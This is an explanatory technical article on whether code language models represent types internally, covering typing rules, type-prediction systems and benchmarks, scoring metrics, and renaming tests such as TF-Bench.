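# Whether code models and neural theorem provers represent types internally

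## What types are and what it would mean for a model to represent them

In programming, a type is a category of values, such as whole numbers, pieces of text or lists. OpenDSA's *Complete Catalog*, a university textbook, describes a type system as the types and typing rules a language uses to help programmers avoid type errors, which are attempts to perform an operation on a value for which it makes no sense, such as reversing the number 7. Language models for code propose types for programs in TypeScript and Python, and write code that must pass an automatic type check. Neural theorem provers, which are language models that write formal proofs, work in systems such as Lean and Coq, where every mathematical statement is itself a type. A model could do these tasks well because it has learned something that works like the typing rules, or because it predicts answers from variable names and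 code in its training data. Correct answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

A two-line Python function is enough to show the difficulty:

```python
def palindrome(s):
    return s[::-1] == s
```

The expression `s[::-1]` is `s` in reverse order, and `==` tests whether two values are equal, so the function returns True for "level" and False for "lever". Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, use this function to illustrate the task of supplying a type for `s`. They expect the answer `str`, Python's type for text strings.

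### Annotations, checkers and one typing rule

A type annotation is text in a program that states the type of a variable, argument or result. With annotations, the first line of the example becomes `def palindrome(s: str) -> bool:`. Python's *Type system concepts*, a chapter of the language's typing specification, treats types like these as sets of possible values, so `bool` is the set containing True and False, and `str` is the set of all Python strings. A type checker is a program that applies the typing rules to source code and reports violations without running the code.

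Because the checker never runs the code, its result can differ from what the program would do. The call `palindrome([1, 2, 1])` returns True, since Python can reverse and compare lists as well as strings. But if the parameter is annotated `s: str`, the checker reports an error, because a list of numbers is not a string. Knowing the types in a program therefore differs from knowing how the program will behave, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

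Typing rules have the form of small deductions. The rule for calling a function is this:

```
Γ ⊢ f : A → B        Γ ⊢ a : A
------------------------------
        Γ ⊢ f(a) : B
```

Γ (gamma) lists the known types of the variables in use, ⊢ means that what follows it can be derived from Γ, and A → B is the type of functions that take an A and return a B. If both statements above the line hold, the one below it holds too, so if `f` has type A → B and `a` has type A, then `f(a)` has type B.

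Suppose a record contains `palindrome : str → bool` and `w : str`. To type the call `palindrome(w)`, the checker looks up `palindrome` and finds that A is `str` and B is `bool`. It then looks up `w` and finds `str`, so A is the same in both places and the call has type `bool`. The call `palindrome(palindrome(w))` produces an error because the outer call needs a `str` but the inner call has type `bool`, so no choice of A satisfies both statements above the line. Running the code would also fail, because Python cannot reverse `True`. The entry `palindrome : str → bool` comes from a companion rule for definitions. Under this rule, the checker assumes that `s` is a `str`, works out that the reversed string is a `str` and the comparison a `bool`, and concludes that the function takes `str` to `bool`.

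The rule applies to every `f` and every `a`, including functions that nobody has written yet. To have learned the rule, a model would have to pick up this generality rather than many facts about common functions.

The rule for function calls above has a counterpart in logic, and Lean and Coq depend on it. Both are proof assistants, programs in which people write proofs that a computer can check. They treat propositions as types. As *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, the proposition "A implies B" corresponds to the type of functions from A to B, and writing such a function proves the proposition. A proof is thus a term, or expression, whose type states the theorem. By the same rule, applying a proof of "A implies B" to a proof of A gives a proof of B, and the computer can check a proof by checking types.

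### One most general answer, or many acceptable ones

Type inference means deriving a type from code by rules, without annotations. In the Hindley–Milner family of type systems, which underlies the functional languages ML and Haskell, any expression that can be typed has a most general type, and all its other types are special cases of that one. In *Principal type-schemes for functional programs*, Damas and Milner (1982) presented an algorithm, W, and proved that it finds the most general type of any expression in the core of ML that can be typed.

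A Haskell programmer might write the example as `palindrome s = reverse s == s`. Inference begins by giving `s` an unknown type, β. The function `reverse` takes a list of elements of some type α and returns another list of α, so β has to be "list of α". The operator `==` takes two values of the same type and returns a truth value. Both sides are lists of α, so they match. Haskell also requires α to support equality tests. Nothing else in the code narrows α down, so the result is a function from lists of α to truth values, for any such α. A Haskell string is a list of characters, so the versions for strings and for lists of numbers are both special cases of this type, and inference works without picking one.

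He and colleagues built their test of language models on Haskell because of this uniqueness. Each function has one correct signature, apart from the names of type variables, and a compiler can verify it. They consider Python's type system, which is optional and has deliberate gaps, inadequate for a rigorous test of reasoning.

Those gaps belong to the design. Python with annotations and TypeScript both use gradual typing, which lets typed and untyped code mix in one program. Python's specification provides a special type, `Any`, for values whose type the checker does not know, and the checker should report no error on such a value if some type could make the operation valid. `Any` is easy to confuse with `object`, the type of all Python values, but the checker treats the two in nearly opposite ways. On an `object` it permits only operations that work for every value in the language. The palindrome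 function shows how much room this leaves:

| Annotation for `s` | Does the function pass the checker? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `str` | Yes | The reverse of a string is a string |
| `list[int]` | Yes | The reverse of a list is a list |
| `tuple[int, ...]` | Yes | The same holds for tuples, Python's fixed sequences |
| `Any` | Yes | The checker assumes that a suitable type exists |
| `object` | No | Some Python values have no reverse |
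| `int` | No | A whole number has no reverse |

For languages like this, type prediction means proposing an annotation for partly typed code. Companies such as Airbnb, Dropbox and Slack each spent several years adding annotations by hand, and rule-based methods for automating this cover small functional languages but have not scaled to modern ones. Lucchetti and Guha adopt a definition under which a prediction succeeds if the program still passes the type checker with the annotation added. This is a lenient measure of understanding, since `Any` would pass almost everywhere while giving the programmer no information. In their experiments, they use a stricter standard and require the model to predict the annotation the programmer wrote.

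For the palindrome function, typing rules alone can't determine that stricter target, because reversal and equality work equally well on strings, lists and tuples. The preference for `str` rests on the function's name and on convention, since a palindrome is usually a word or phrase and Python programmers often call a string `s`. Human readers rightly use the same clues. If the function is renamed `g` and its argument `x`, `list` becomes about as good an answer as `str`. Switching the prediction from `str` to `list` then breaks no typing rule, whereas switching to `int` does. An experiment that counts both switches simply as errors loses this distinction.

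### How the question reaches the model

Most code models write text from left to right, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token depends only on those before it. A type annotation comes before the body of the function, so after `def palindrome(s:` a model has only the names `palindrome` and `s` from which to predict the type. Fill-in-the-middle prompting changes the order of the text so that the model can use the body too. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, moved a span from the middle of each of many training documents to its end, and found that models learned to fill gaps this way with no loss in ordinary left-to-right writing. In the recipe that Lucchetti and Guha describe, about half of the training items are reordered this way, with special markers in front of the text before the gap, the text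 after it and the missing piece. A prompt for the example therefore contains everything up to the colon, then the closing bracket and the body, then the marker for the missing piece. What the model writes next is its prediction, which can now depend on the operations on `s`.

The model is a transformer, and at each token position it has a vector of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. It starts as the embedding, a vector that identifies the token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Components called attention heads copy information from the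 stream at one position into the stream at another. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. In the palindrome prompt, the stream at the last marker starts with no information about `s`, so everything that favours `str` has to arrive there through attention heads. Lucchetti and Guha hypothesise that their models build up a representation of the type at this position.

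### Three explanations of a correct answer

Suppose the model fills in `str`. It may have guessed from names and hardly used the body of the function. Lucchetti and Guha give the example of a model that answers "integer" because a variable is called `n`, and the word "palindrome" is a far stronger hint than `n`.

The model may instead have recalled the code. Palindrome checkers are a common beginner exercise, and a model trained on public code has very probably seen many copies, some with the annotation. He and colleagues worry about this in their own material, since the standard Haskell functions they use are older than the models and may well be in the training data. Recall differs from reliance on names because it depends on the whole passage being familiar, including the function's body.

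Or the model may have done something that follows the typing rules. It would then have registered that the code reverses `s` and compares the result with `s`, and narrowed the possibilities to types that allow both. Even this model needs the name or the convention to get from there to `str`, so the example as it stands cannot tell the three accounts apart. A better test needs a case where they disagree:

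```python
def check(k: Callable[[int], str], a):
    return palindrome(k(a))
```

`Callable[[int], str]` is Python's notation for a function that takes an `int` and returns a `str`. The rule for function calls gives `a` the type `int`, because `a` goes into `k` and only the output of `k` goes into `palindrome`. The name `a` doesn't indicate a type, and the nearest suggestive word, "palindrome", suggests `str`.

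| Account | When names change | When the code is new | When types must be combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues from names | Accuracy falls, and a misleading name pulls the answer with it | Accuracy holds as long as the names are conventional | The answer follows suggestive words nearby: `str` for `a` |
| Recall of familiar code | Accuracy falls as the text loses its resemblance to the original | Accuracy falls, perhaps to a guess at the commonest types | Correct for combinations that are common in training code |
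| Something that follows the typing rules | No change wherever the code settles the type | Accuracy holds | `int` for `a`, and correct for unfamiliar combinations too |

A fall in accuracy after renaming does not distinguish reliance on names from recall, since both predict it. Nor does it rule out a working mechanism that the strange-looking code failed to trigger. Lucchetti and Guha interpret their own models' errors this way, arguing that the edits stop the model from treating the task as one of supplying a type. Tests on new code have a different problem, because training sets this large make it hard to be sure that any code is new. The accounts can also all be true of one model, which might apply something like a rule to simple calls, rely on names where the rules leave a choice, and reproduce the palindrome function from memory.

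### What "represent" can mean

For these reasons, some researchers study the model's activations, the vectors it computes while producing an answer, as well as the answers. The claim that a model "represents" types can then mean several things, and people often cite evidence for a weak version to support a strong one.

The weakest version of the claim is that type information can be read from the activations. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier, on the vectors while keeping the model fixed. If a probe can identify the variable as a string from the vector at `s`, the information is there in some form. But the vector may also carry traces of the name "palindrome", and a probe that had only learned to associate that word with `str` would score just as well. The model also might never use the information the probe finds.

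The claim that the model uses the information is stronger, and testing it requires an intervention. An experimenter could replace the pattern that stands for `str` with the pattern that stands for `int` partway through a run. If the model then writes `int`, and a random change of the same size does not have that effect, the pattern helps cause the prediction. Its role may still be shallow, because a vector that only raises the score of the token `str` would pass this test, and a model could contain such a vector without anything resembling a typing rule.

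The strongest claim is that the model combines type information as the rules require. Suppose an experimenter alters the model's internal record of `k` in the `check` function, so that `k` takes a `float` (a decimal number) and still returns a `str`. The model's prediction for `a` should change from `int` to `float`, and its prediction for `k(a)` should stay the same. If the experimenter alters the recorded return type of `k` instead, the prediction for `a` should stay the same and the model should now treat the call to `palindrome` as a type error. These results would have to hold for functions and types that were not used to find the patterns, because a model that had memorised enough signatures could imitate the rule on familiar ones. This ability could also be partial. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, so a model might combine types correctly across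 one call, or three, but fail on a chain of ten.

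## Predicting types in TypeScript and Python, and scoring the predictions

Researchers trained models to predict types long before language models could write whole programs, and scores on this task are still the most plentiful evidence about what code models have learned about types. The meaning of a score depends on what the predictor takes as input, which types it can output, and whether a type checker has already removed predictions that cause type errors.

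### What the predictor reads

JSNice (2015) was an early type predictor for JavaScript, the untyped language that TypeScript extends. Its input was a network of dependencies among a program's variables. *Advanced Graph-Based Deep Learning for Probabilistic Type Inference* (2020) describes JSNice as learning statistical correlations among the nodes of these networks and using them to infer primitive types, such as numbers and strings.

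DeepTyper (2018) reads a program as a plain sequence of tokens. Yee and Guha (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, compare it to machine translation. A neural network reads the tokens in both directions and outputs one type per token, so a variable that occurs five times gets five predictions. An extra layer is meant to make these predictions agree but doesn't guarantee it, and they disagreed for 15.4% of variables.

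NL2Type (2019) predicted types from natural-language clues such as names and comments, and TypeWriter (2019) combined such clues with the code itself.

Later systems looked beyond the function itself, because the evidence for a parameter's type is often in the code that calls the function. TypeT5 (2023) adds the function's callers and callees to its input, along with the types it has already predicted. TypeGen (2023) prompts a language model with relevant slices of code, a list of available types and worked examples of reasoning, and TypePro (2026) takes its slices from several functions. But the choice of context can also depend on names. Oh, Pradel and Oh (2026), in *Prompt Less, Infer More*, point out that for a call such as `k.kind(name)`, TypeT5 retrieves every function called `kind`, including those of classes that `k` can't belong to.

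### LambdaNet's dependency graph

LambdaNet is worth following in detail because its designers kept evidence from typing rules apart from evidence from names, and then removed each in turn. Wei, Goyal and colleagues (2020), in *LambdaNet*, convert a TypeScript project into a graph whose nodes are unknown types. A small program modelled on their example shows how:

```typescript
class Recipe { title; minutes; }

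function update(recipe) {
    recipe.minutes = readNumber("minutes.txt");
}
```

A human reader would guess that `recipe` is a `Recipe` and `minutes` is a number. The typing rules don't fully determine these types, because `recipe` could belong to any class with a `minutes` field.

An automatic analysis gives every expression its own unknown type. Here τ₁ stands for the type of the field `minutes` in the class `Recipe`, τ₂ for the class itself, τ₃ for the type of the parameter `recipe`, τ₄ for the type of the expression `recipe.minutes` and τ₅ for the type of the result of `readNumber`. The analysis then connects these unknowns with labelled edges. Wei and colleagues call an edge logical if it follows from the typing rules and contextual if it is only a hint.

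| Edge | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Access(τ₄, τ₃) | τ₄ is the type of the field `minutes` of τ₃ | Logical |
| Assign(τ₄, τ₅) | The program assigns a value of type τ₅ to something of type τ₄ | Logical |
| NameSimilar(τ₃, τ₂) | "recipe" and "Recipe" share a word | Contextual |
| Usage(τ₃, τ₄; τ₂, τ₁; …) | Links `recipe` and `recipe.minutes` to every class with a field `minutes`, and to that field | Contextual |

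A neural network then passes information along the edges. Each unknown has a vector of 32 numbers, and all unknowns start with the same vector. In each round, every edge computes messages from the vectors it connects, and every node adds up the messages it receives:

```
v_n(t) = v_n(t−1) + Σ_e  w_e · M · m_e(t)
```

Here v_n(t) is the vector of node n after round t, m_e(t) is the message arriving along edge e, and M is a learned matrix. The weights w_e add up to 1 and depend on how well each message fits the node's current vector.

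After one round, the vector for τ₃ can reflect the resemblance between `recipe` and `Recipe`, and the vector for τ₄ can reflect the value that `readNumber` supplies. In later rounds, the Usage edge compares τ₃ with all the classes that have a `minutes` field. If `Recipe` fits best, the evidence for "number" flows mainly to its field, τ₁. At the end, a small network computes a score s(n, c) for each unknown n and each candidate type c, and the model converts the scores to probabilities:

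```
P(n has type c) = exp(s(n, c)) / Σ_c′ exp(s(n, c′))
```

On 60 test projects, the top prediction matched the developer's annotation 64.2% of the time. Accuracy rose from 41.9% with one round to 58.8% with two and 62.0% with four, so the network gained from evidence several steps away.

Wei and colleagues also trained four-round versions without some of the edges. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 47.5% without the contextual edges and to 36.2% without the logical ones, though training was unstable without the logical edges, which may explain part of that drop. A baseline that picked the type whose name shared the most words with the variable's name got 24.1% of project-defined types right and under 1% of library types.

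So names and structure both contributed, and neither came close to the full result alone. However, LambdaNet is weak evidence that a model can learn typing rules on its own, because its designers built the relevant relations into the graph and the network only had to learn how to use them. A code model that reads plain text also has to learn the relations themselves, such as that an assignment links two types.

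### A list of known types, or free text

Early predictors chose from a list of types. DeepTyper's list had 11,830 types, all from its training data, so it could never predict a class that was new to it. LambdaNet chose from the 100 most common library types and all the classes defined in the project. It could predict project classes because each one has its own node in the graph.

Lists work better than one might expect because a few types, such as strings and numbers, account for a large share of annotations, followed by a long tail of rare types. *Typilus* (2020), which introduced a predictor for Python, found that rare types made up 32% of its corpus and argued that a fixed list limits accuracy. LambdaNet's results indirectly show how much the common types contribute to accuracy. With zero rounds of message passing, all its unknowns have the same vector, so the model has to give the same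 answer for every variable in a project, but it still scored 13.6%.

Typilus and Type4Py (2022) avoid the fixed list of types by learning a measure of similarity. They compare a variable with examples whose types are known and propose the types of the closest ones, so they can predict a new type once there is an example of it.

Large language models write the type as text, so they can in principle produce any type. *Type Prediction With Program Decomposition and Fill-in-the-Type Training* (2023) introduced OpenTau, which trains a model to fill in types and breaks the program into smaller parts. Yee and Guha used InCoder, a general code model with fill-in-the-middle training, and found that it often continued past the type and invented an extra parameter. They kept the part of its output that formed a valid type. A model may also write a well-formed name for a type that doesn't exist in the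 program. In tests on twelve Python projects, *Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,217 errors from undefined names in TypeGen's output and 1,496 in that of TIGER, another predictor that generates types as text.

### Searching with a type checker

Individually plausible predictions can conflict with each other. Pradel, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *TypeWriter*, therefore added a search that uses a type checker. Suppose a predictor has to annotate this program, which has six gaps, one for each parameter and each result:

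```python
def normalise(text):
    return text.lower()

def palindrome(s):
    return s[::-1] == s

def count_palindromes(words):
    return sum(palindrome(normalise(w)) for w in words)
```

The neural model supplies a ranked list of candidates for each gap. With five candidates per gap, plus the option of leaving it empty, this tiny program has 6⁶, or 46,656, possible versions. Checking every version of a real file would take far too long. According to *Neural Software Analysis* (2020), TypeWriter guides its search by the number of errors from the checker, trying to fill as many gaps as possible without adding new errors.

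Suppose the top candidate is right everywhere except for `s`, where the model ranks `list[str]` first and `str` second. With all the top candidates in place, the checker reports one error, in the last line, where `palindrome` takes a list but is given the string that `normalise` returns. The search could remove the error by leaving `s` without an annotation, but the second candidate, `str`, removes it without leaving a gap, so the search chooses `str`. Changing the result type of `normalise` would only have moved the error to the body of that function.

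*TypeWriter* tested its tool on code at Facebook and 1,137 open-source projects. The tool's top predictions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.64 for return types and 0.57 for argument types. With the search, the tool could fully annotate between 14% and 44% of files with types that passed the checker.

Combining the model with a type checker clearly helps users, but it makes it harder to tell what the model has learned, since the checker supplies the knowledge of typing rules and the model may only supply good guesses. The same applies to newer systems that send the checker's error messages back to a language model, and to type-constrained decoding, which blocks ill-typed code as the model writes it.

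### What counts as correct

Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if it exactly matches the developer's annotation. Top-1 accuracy considers only the first prediction, while top-5 accuracy counts a success if any of the first five is correct. LambdaNet scores 64.2% on top-1 accuracy and 84.5% on top-5.

The six gaps above show how exact match and type checking can disagree. Suppose the developer wrote `str` for `text` and `s`, `list[str]` for `words`, and `str`, `bool` and `int` for the three results.

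| Prediction | Exact matches | Does the program pass the checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the developer's | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| `Iterable[str]` for `words` | 5 of 6 | Yes, since the function only loops over `words` |
| `str` for `words` | 5 of 6 | Yes, since looping over a string gives strings |
| `list[str]` for `s` | 5 of 6 | No, because the last line passes a string |
| `Any` everywhere | 0 of 6 | Yes |

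Three of these predictions have the same accuracy. One is a reasonable alternative, one breaks the program, and one passes but misrepresents the function as counting palindromic letters in a string. A caller elsewhere that passed a list of words would trigger an error.

The gap between annotation accuracy and the program pass rate widens as programs get larger. If 95% of annotations were acceptable and errors were independent, a program with 20 annotations would pass about 36% of the time and one with 50 annotations about 8%. Real errors cluster, so these figures are rough, but a model with respectable annotation accuracy can still fail on almost every large program.

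Some evaluations compare only the outer type instead of requiring an exact match, so `list[int]` counts as correct when the answer is `list[str]`. LambdaNet's figures are calculated this way, because it treats all lists as one type and all functions as another. This leaves out the part of the task where typing rules can help most, since the type inside the brackets often has to come from another part of the program.

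Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TypyBench*, use a graded score called TypeSim. For simple types it compares the sets of operations that each type supports:

```
s(t, t′) = |ops(t) ∩ ops(t′)| / |ops(t) ∪ ops(t′)|
```

TypeSim scores two types by dividing the number of operations they share by the number that at least one of them has, leaving out those common to all objects. It gives `int` and `float` 0.6 and `int` and `str` 0.06. For types with arguments, it averages the outer and inner scores. `List` and `Sequence` score 0.7, so `List[int]` and `Sequence[float]` score (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65. This gives credit for close predictions that exact match would count as failures, but a close prediction can still make a program fail type checking. For example, a function that appends to its argument passes the checker if the argument is annotated as `List` but not if it is annotated as `Sequence`.

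An average over all annotations also hides the difference between common and rare types. LambdaNet correctly predicted 66.9% of library types but only 53.4% of those defined in the project. Dong and colleagues found lower TypeSim scores for rare types in 40 of 50 Python projects. Familiarity helps a model least with rare and project-defined types, so its accuracy on them is better evidence of whether it has learned typing rules than its accuracy on common types such as `str`.

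### The test on whole packages

Yee and Guha argued in 2023 that accuracy was the wrong measure for converting JavaScript to TypeScript, and asked instead whether the converted code passes the TypeScript checker. They started with the 1,000 most downloaded packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry, and kept 513 whose dependencies all had types. Of these, 371 had type declarations that people had written in separate files, and the other 142 had never had types.

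Yee and Guha's tool, TypeWeaver, converts each package to a module system that preserves types when one file imports another. It then runs DeepTyper, LambdaNet or InCoder, inserts the predicted types into the source code and runs the TypeScript compiler with strict mode off. Yee and Guha also counted trivial annotations, such as `any`, in the files that passed, and compared the predictions with human-written types where they existed.

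| Result (2023) | DeepTyper | LambdaNet | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages that pass the checker | 20.7% | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Files without errors | 43.4% | 25.2% | 69.2% |
| Trivial annotations in files without errors | about 60% | about 25% | about 40% |
| Exact match with human-written types | 32.1% | 41.5% | 27.3% |

LambdaNet was the most accurate of the three but had the fewest packages that passed. This is partly because DeepTyper often predicted types that impose no constraints (third row), which lowers accuracy but makes errors less likely. The tool used InCoder only for function parameters, so InCoder had fewer chances to be wrong than the other two. One package with over 400 files also raised InCoder's file score considerably. Before the module conversion, 56.1% of InCoder's files were free of errors.

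Type checking can reject mostly correct annotations and accept wrong ones, and both happened with a package called decamelize. DeepTyper correctly annotated both parameters of a helper function as strings, but the code failed type checking because DeepTyper also annotated the constant that holds the function as a string. LambdaNet annotated one of the same parameters as a number, although the package passes it a string. The code still passed type checking because LambdaNet gave the constant the type `Function`, which accepts any arguments.

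Some failures result from the code itself. In the package array-unique, one variable is a number in one loop and a string in another. Only loose annotations pass the type checker, and the proper solution is to rewrite the code with two variables. Even a model that encoded TypeScript's rules perfectly would have to choose between a loose annotation and an error.

The packages without published types help test for recall, since a model had no official answers to memorise. They passed somewhat more often than the others (27% against 18% for DeepTyper, and 21% against 18% for InCoder), so the comparison gives no sign of recall. It doesn't rule out recall, because these packages were also smaller and offered fewer opportunities for error. Among packages without dependencies, those never typed averaged about 200 lines of code, and the rest averaged 430.

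### Whole repositories and newer models

The models in that study now look old. In July 2025, TypyBench tested large language models on 50 Python repositories from which Dong and colleagues had removed all type annotations. These large language models date from 2024 and annotated one file at a time. Dong and colleagues scored the predictions with TypeSim and also counted the errors that mypy, a widely used Python type checker, reported for the whole repository.

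The best models had similar TypeSim scores but very different error counts. GPT-4o scored 0.804 and averaged 366 errors per repository, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.788 and averaged 127. The developers' annotations averaged 142, although Claude did worse than the developers on 29 repositories. A low error count can also come from missing annotations. Llama 3 8B averaged only 188 errors, but it left out about half of the annotations.

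GPT-4o had a clearer weakness on nested types. It exactly matched 79% of types without nesting, 65% at the second level, 50% at the third and 35% at the fifth. Exact match is a harsher measure for longer types, which have more parts to get wrong and more acceptable variants. GPT-4o's TypeSim score fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, so most of its failures on deeply nested types were close to the target.

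For each of three small repositories, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the files at once. Errors fell from 84 to 15, from 17 to 4 and from 6 to 0, which suggests that some inconsistencies came from missing information rather than from a failure to learn the rules. But TypeSim fell sharply in two of the three repositories, perhaps because the model had trouble producing so much output in the right format.

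Sun and colleagues separated the effects of context and checking in December 2025. Their system, PyTIR, gives a language model the relevant dependencies from across a repository and uses mypy to catch conflicts. They tested it with DeepSeek-V3 on twelve repositories:

| Version of PyTIR (2025) | Exact match | New type errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model with neither addition | 0.72 | 4,186 |
| With dependencies, without checker | 0.81 | 3,478 |
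| With checker, without dependencies | 0.81 | 659 |
| With both | 0.84 | 554 |

The two middle rows have the same accuracy, but one has five times as many errors as the other. The difference comes partly from better types and partly from PyTIR writing `Any` when it can't resolve a conflict.

By October 2026, general coding assistants had overtaken most of the specialised predictors. Oh and colleagues removed every annotation from twelve of the TypyBench projects and measured exact match on function parameters and results. TypeGen reached 46.5%, TIGER 49.8% and TypeT5 69.3%. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, reached 84.1% with the model GLM-4.7. Oh and colleagues' own system, SALT, infers what it can from typing rules, then asks a language model about the rest. It reached 85.8% with the same model.

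Scores on different tests are hard to compare. Sun and colleagues cite 86.2% for TIGER on ManyTypes4Py, a 2021 benchmark, far above the 49.8% it achieved here. They attribute the general drop on real repositories to dependencies between functions.

With GPT-5.5, Aider scored 92.7% and SALT 93.1%, but this was an easier test. To save money, Oh and colleagues removed annotations from only 10% of the files, so the model could still use the typed code in the other 90%. All twelve projects also date from before 2024, so a recent model was very probably trained on the original annotations. Dong and colleagues had already found an average TypeSim of 0.705 on repositories created before 2024 and 0.649 on newer ones. Other differences between old and new projects could explain that gap, but models partly recalling the answers would also produce it.

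SALT's typing-rule analysis, used alone, correctly filled 27% of the gaps, and 95% of the types it proposed were right. *Typify* (2026) also infers types for whole projects from how the code uses its values, without any training data. A more powerful analysis might fill more gaps, but some annotations express an intention that the code doesn't contain. In one function that builds and returns a list, the developer had written `Sequence` to avoid promising users specifically a list. SALT's rules gave `list`, which counts as an error.

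One reason to read exact match as a cautious estimate is that many mismatched predictions cause no conflict that a type checker can detect. Oh and colleagues replaced each mismatched prediction with `Any` and ran a checker again, and in about 71% of cases the number of alarms stayed the same. Even so, the annotations by Aider and SALT with GLM-4.7 each led to about 1,000 new alarms across the twelve projects.

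One of Aider's mistakes is the kind that relying on names would produce. A function in the poetry project has a parameter called `cert`, and its caller passes either a `Path` object or nothing. GLM-4.7 had that caller in its prompt, but its written reasoning described `cert` as a "certificate file path" and settled on a string or nothing, on the grounds that programmers commonly store such paths as strings. Oh and colleagues conclude that convention outweighed the more specific evidence in the code. However, they chose this case by hand, and a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its answer.

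## Renaming tests that separate names from program structure

GLM-4.7's mistake with `cert` is only one case. Researchers measure how much models depend on names in general by changing the names in many programs, leaving everything else the same, and comparing the models' answers before and after.

A model can predict some types from names alone. NL2Type, by Malik, Patra and Pradel, predicts the types of JavaScript functions from names and comments. *DLTPy*, by Boone, Langerak and colleagues (2019), takes a similar approach in Python. Its network reads a function's names, comments and return expressions, and it did about as well as NL2Type. This isn't a pure test of names, because the network can also learn from the return expressions. For example, a function that ends in `return a == b` usually returns a `bool`, whatever its variables are called.

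Predictors like these show that names hold usable evidence about types, but they can't measure how much a model relies on that evidence when it also has the rest of the code.

### Building a sound renaming test

A semantics-preserving renaming changes identifiers consistently, so that the program still means the same. This is easy to get wrong:

```python
def longer_than(limit):
    def test(word):
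        return len(word) > limit
    return test
```

The call `longer_than(5)` returns a function that tests whether a word has more than five letters. If a careless script renames `limit` to `word`, the comparison becomes `len(word) > word`, and both occurrences of `word` refer to the inner function's parameter. Python still accepts the file, and a type checker probably will too, since without annotations it has no type information for `word`. The mistake appears only when someone calls the inner function. A sound script therefore gives each variable a name that occurs nowhere else in the program.

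Other names have to stay because code elsewhere depends on them. The function `len` is built into Python, and even `limit` can't be renamed if a caller writes `longer_than(limit=5)`. In Java, a method may override one of the same name in a parent class, and renaming it would break the link. *Unmasking the Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets* (2026), by Dong, Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind TypyBench), uses a script to rename Java code. The script keeps a method's name if the method is marked `@Override` or if the name also appears in a call on some object. It gives all other methods, and all variables, random three-word names such as `RowsGarlickyThump`.

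Compiling the renamed program catches names that the script missed, but it doesn't prove that the meaning is unchanged, because the script could swap two variables of the same type and the program would still compile. A useful extra check is to run a purely rule-based tool on both versions. Dong, Xu and colleagues included SnR, which finds types by solving constraints. Its F1 score on one set of Java snippets was 93.44% both before and after renaming, so the renaming had removed nothing that a rule-based method needs.

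The choice of new names also matters because neutral labels such as `x1` remove information, while misleading names add false information, and a model could handle one kind but fail on the other.

### TF-Bench: 188 Haskell functions with and without their names

A study by He and colleagues applied renaming to Haskell, where the typing rules determine every answer. Its test, TF-Bench, consists of 188 functions from the Prelude, Haskell's standard library of basic functions. About 27% of them have one fixed type, 32% work for values of any type, and 41% work for any type that meets a condition, such as supporting equality tests. For each function, the model receives the function's code and the types of all the functions that code calls, and has to write the function's type. The only other knowledge it needs is Haskell's rules.

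Three rewrites then remove the natural language. Named types such as `Bool` become `T1`, `T2` and so on, type variables become `t1`, `t2`, and functions and operators become `f1`, `f2`. The task for `break`, which splits a list at the first element that passes a test, looks like this in both versions (`::` means "has type", and `[a]` is a list of elements of type `a`):

| Part of the task | Original | Renamed |
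|---|---|---|
| Negation | `not :: Bool -> Bool` | `f3 :: T1 -> T1` |
| Chaining two functions | `(.) :: (b -> c) -> (a -> b) -> a -> c` | `f4 :: (t1 -> t2) -> (t3 -> t1) -> t3 -> t2` |
| Splitting a list where a test first fails | `span :: (a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])` | `f2 :: (t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])` |
| Function to be typed | `break p = span (not . p)` | ``f1 p = f2 (f3 `f4` p)`` |

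The same steps solve the renamed version and the original. The operator `f4` feeds the output of `p` into `f3`, and `f3` accepts only a `T1`, so `p` must return a `T1`. If `t` is the type that `p` accepts, the chained function takes a `t` and returns a `T1`, which matches the first argument of `f2`. Given that function, `f2` takes a list of `t` and returns a pair of such lists. So `f1` has the type `(t -> T1) -> [t] -> ([t], [t])`.

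He and colleagues check each answer by generating a short Haskell program that compiles only if the model's type and the correct type are the same, apart from the names of type variables. A model that writes `Bool` where the renamed task has `T1` fails, because these are now different types.

He and colleagues tested 64 models, without worked examples in the prompt, and averaged three runs of each. All of them did worse on the renamed tasks. The robustness score is the share of the original accuracy that a model keeps:

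```
robustness = renamed accuracy / original accuracy
```

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is 55.85 / 90.42, or about 62%.

| Model | Original | Renamed | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.42% | 55.85% | 62% |
| o3 | 81.91% | 52.66% | 64% |
| o3-mini | 90.43% | 48.40% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.70% | 44.15% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 84.57% | 38.12% | 45% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.72% | 53.01% | 59% |
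| GPT-5 | 83.34% | 51.95% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.34% | 47.52% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.62% | 41.13% | 50% |

OpenAI's o3 has the best robustness score in the table, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more renamed tasks. o3's score is higher because the score is a ratio and o3 did worse on the original tasks, so a high score does not by itself indicate ability. The difference between the two models on the renamed tasks is small, at about six functions.

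The three GPT-5 models score almost the same on the original functions but up to eleven points apart on the renamed ones. The renamed tasks therefore measure something that the originals don't, at least among models this good.

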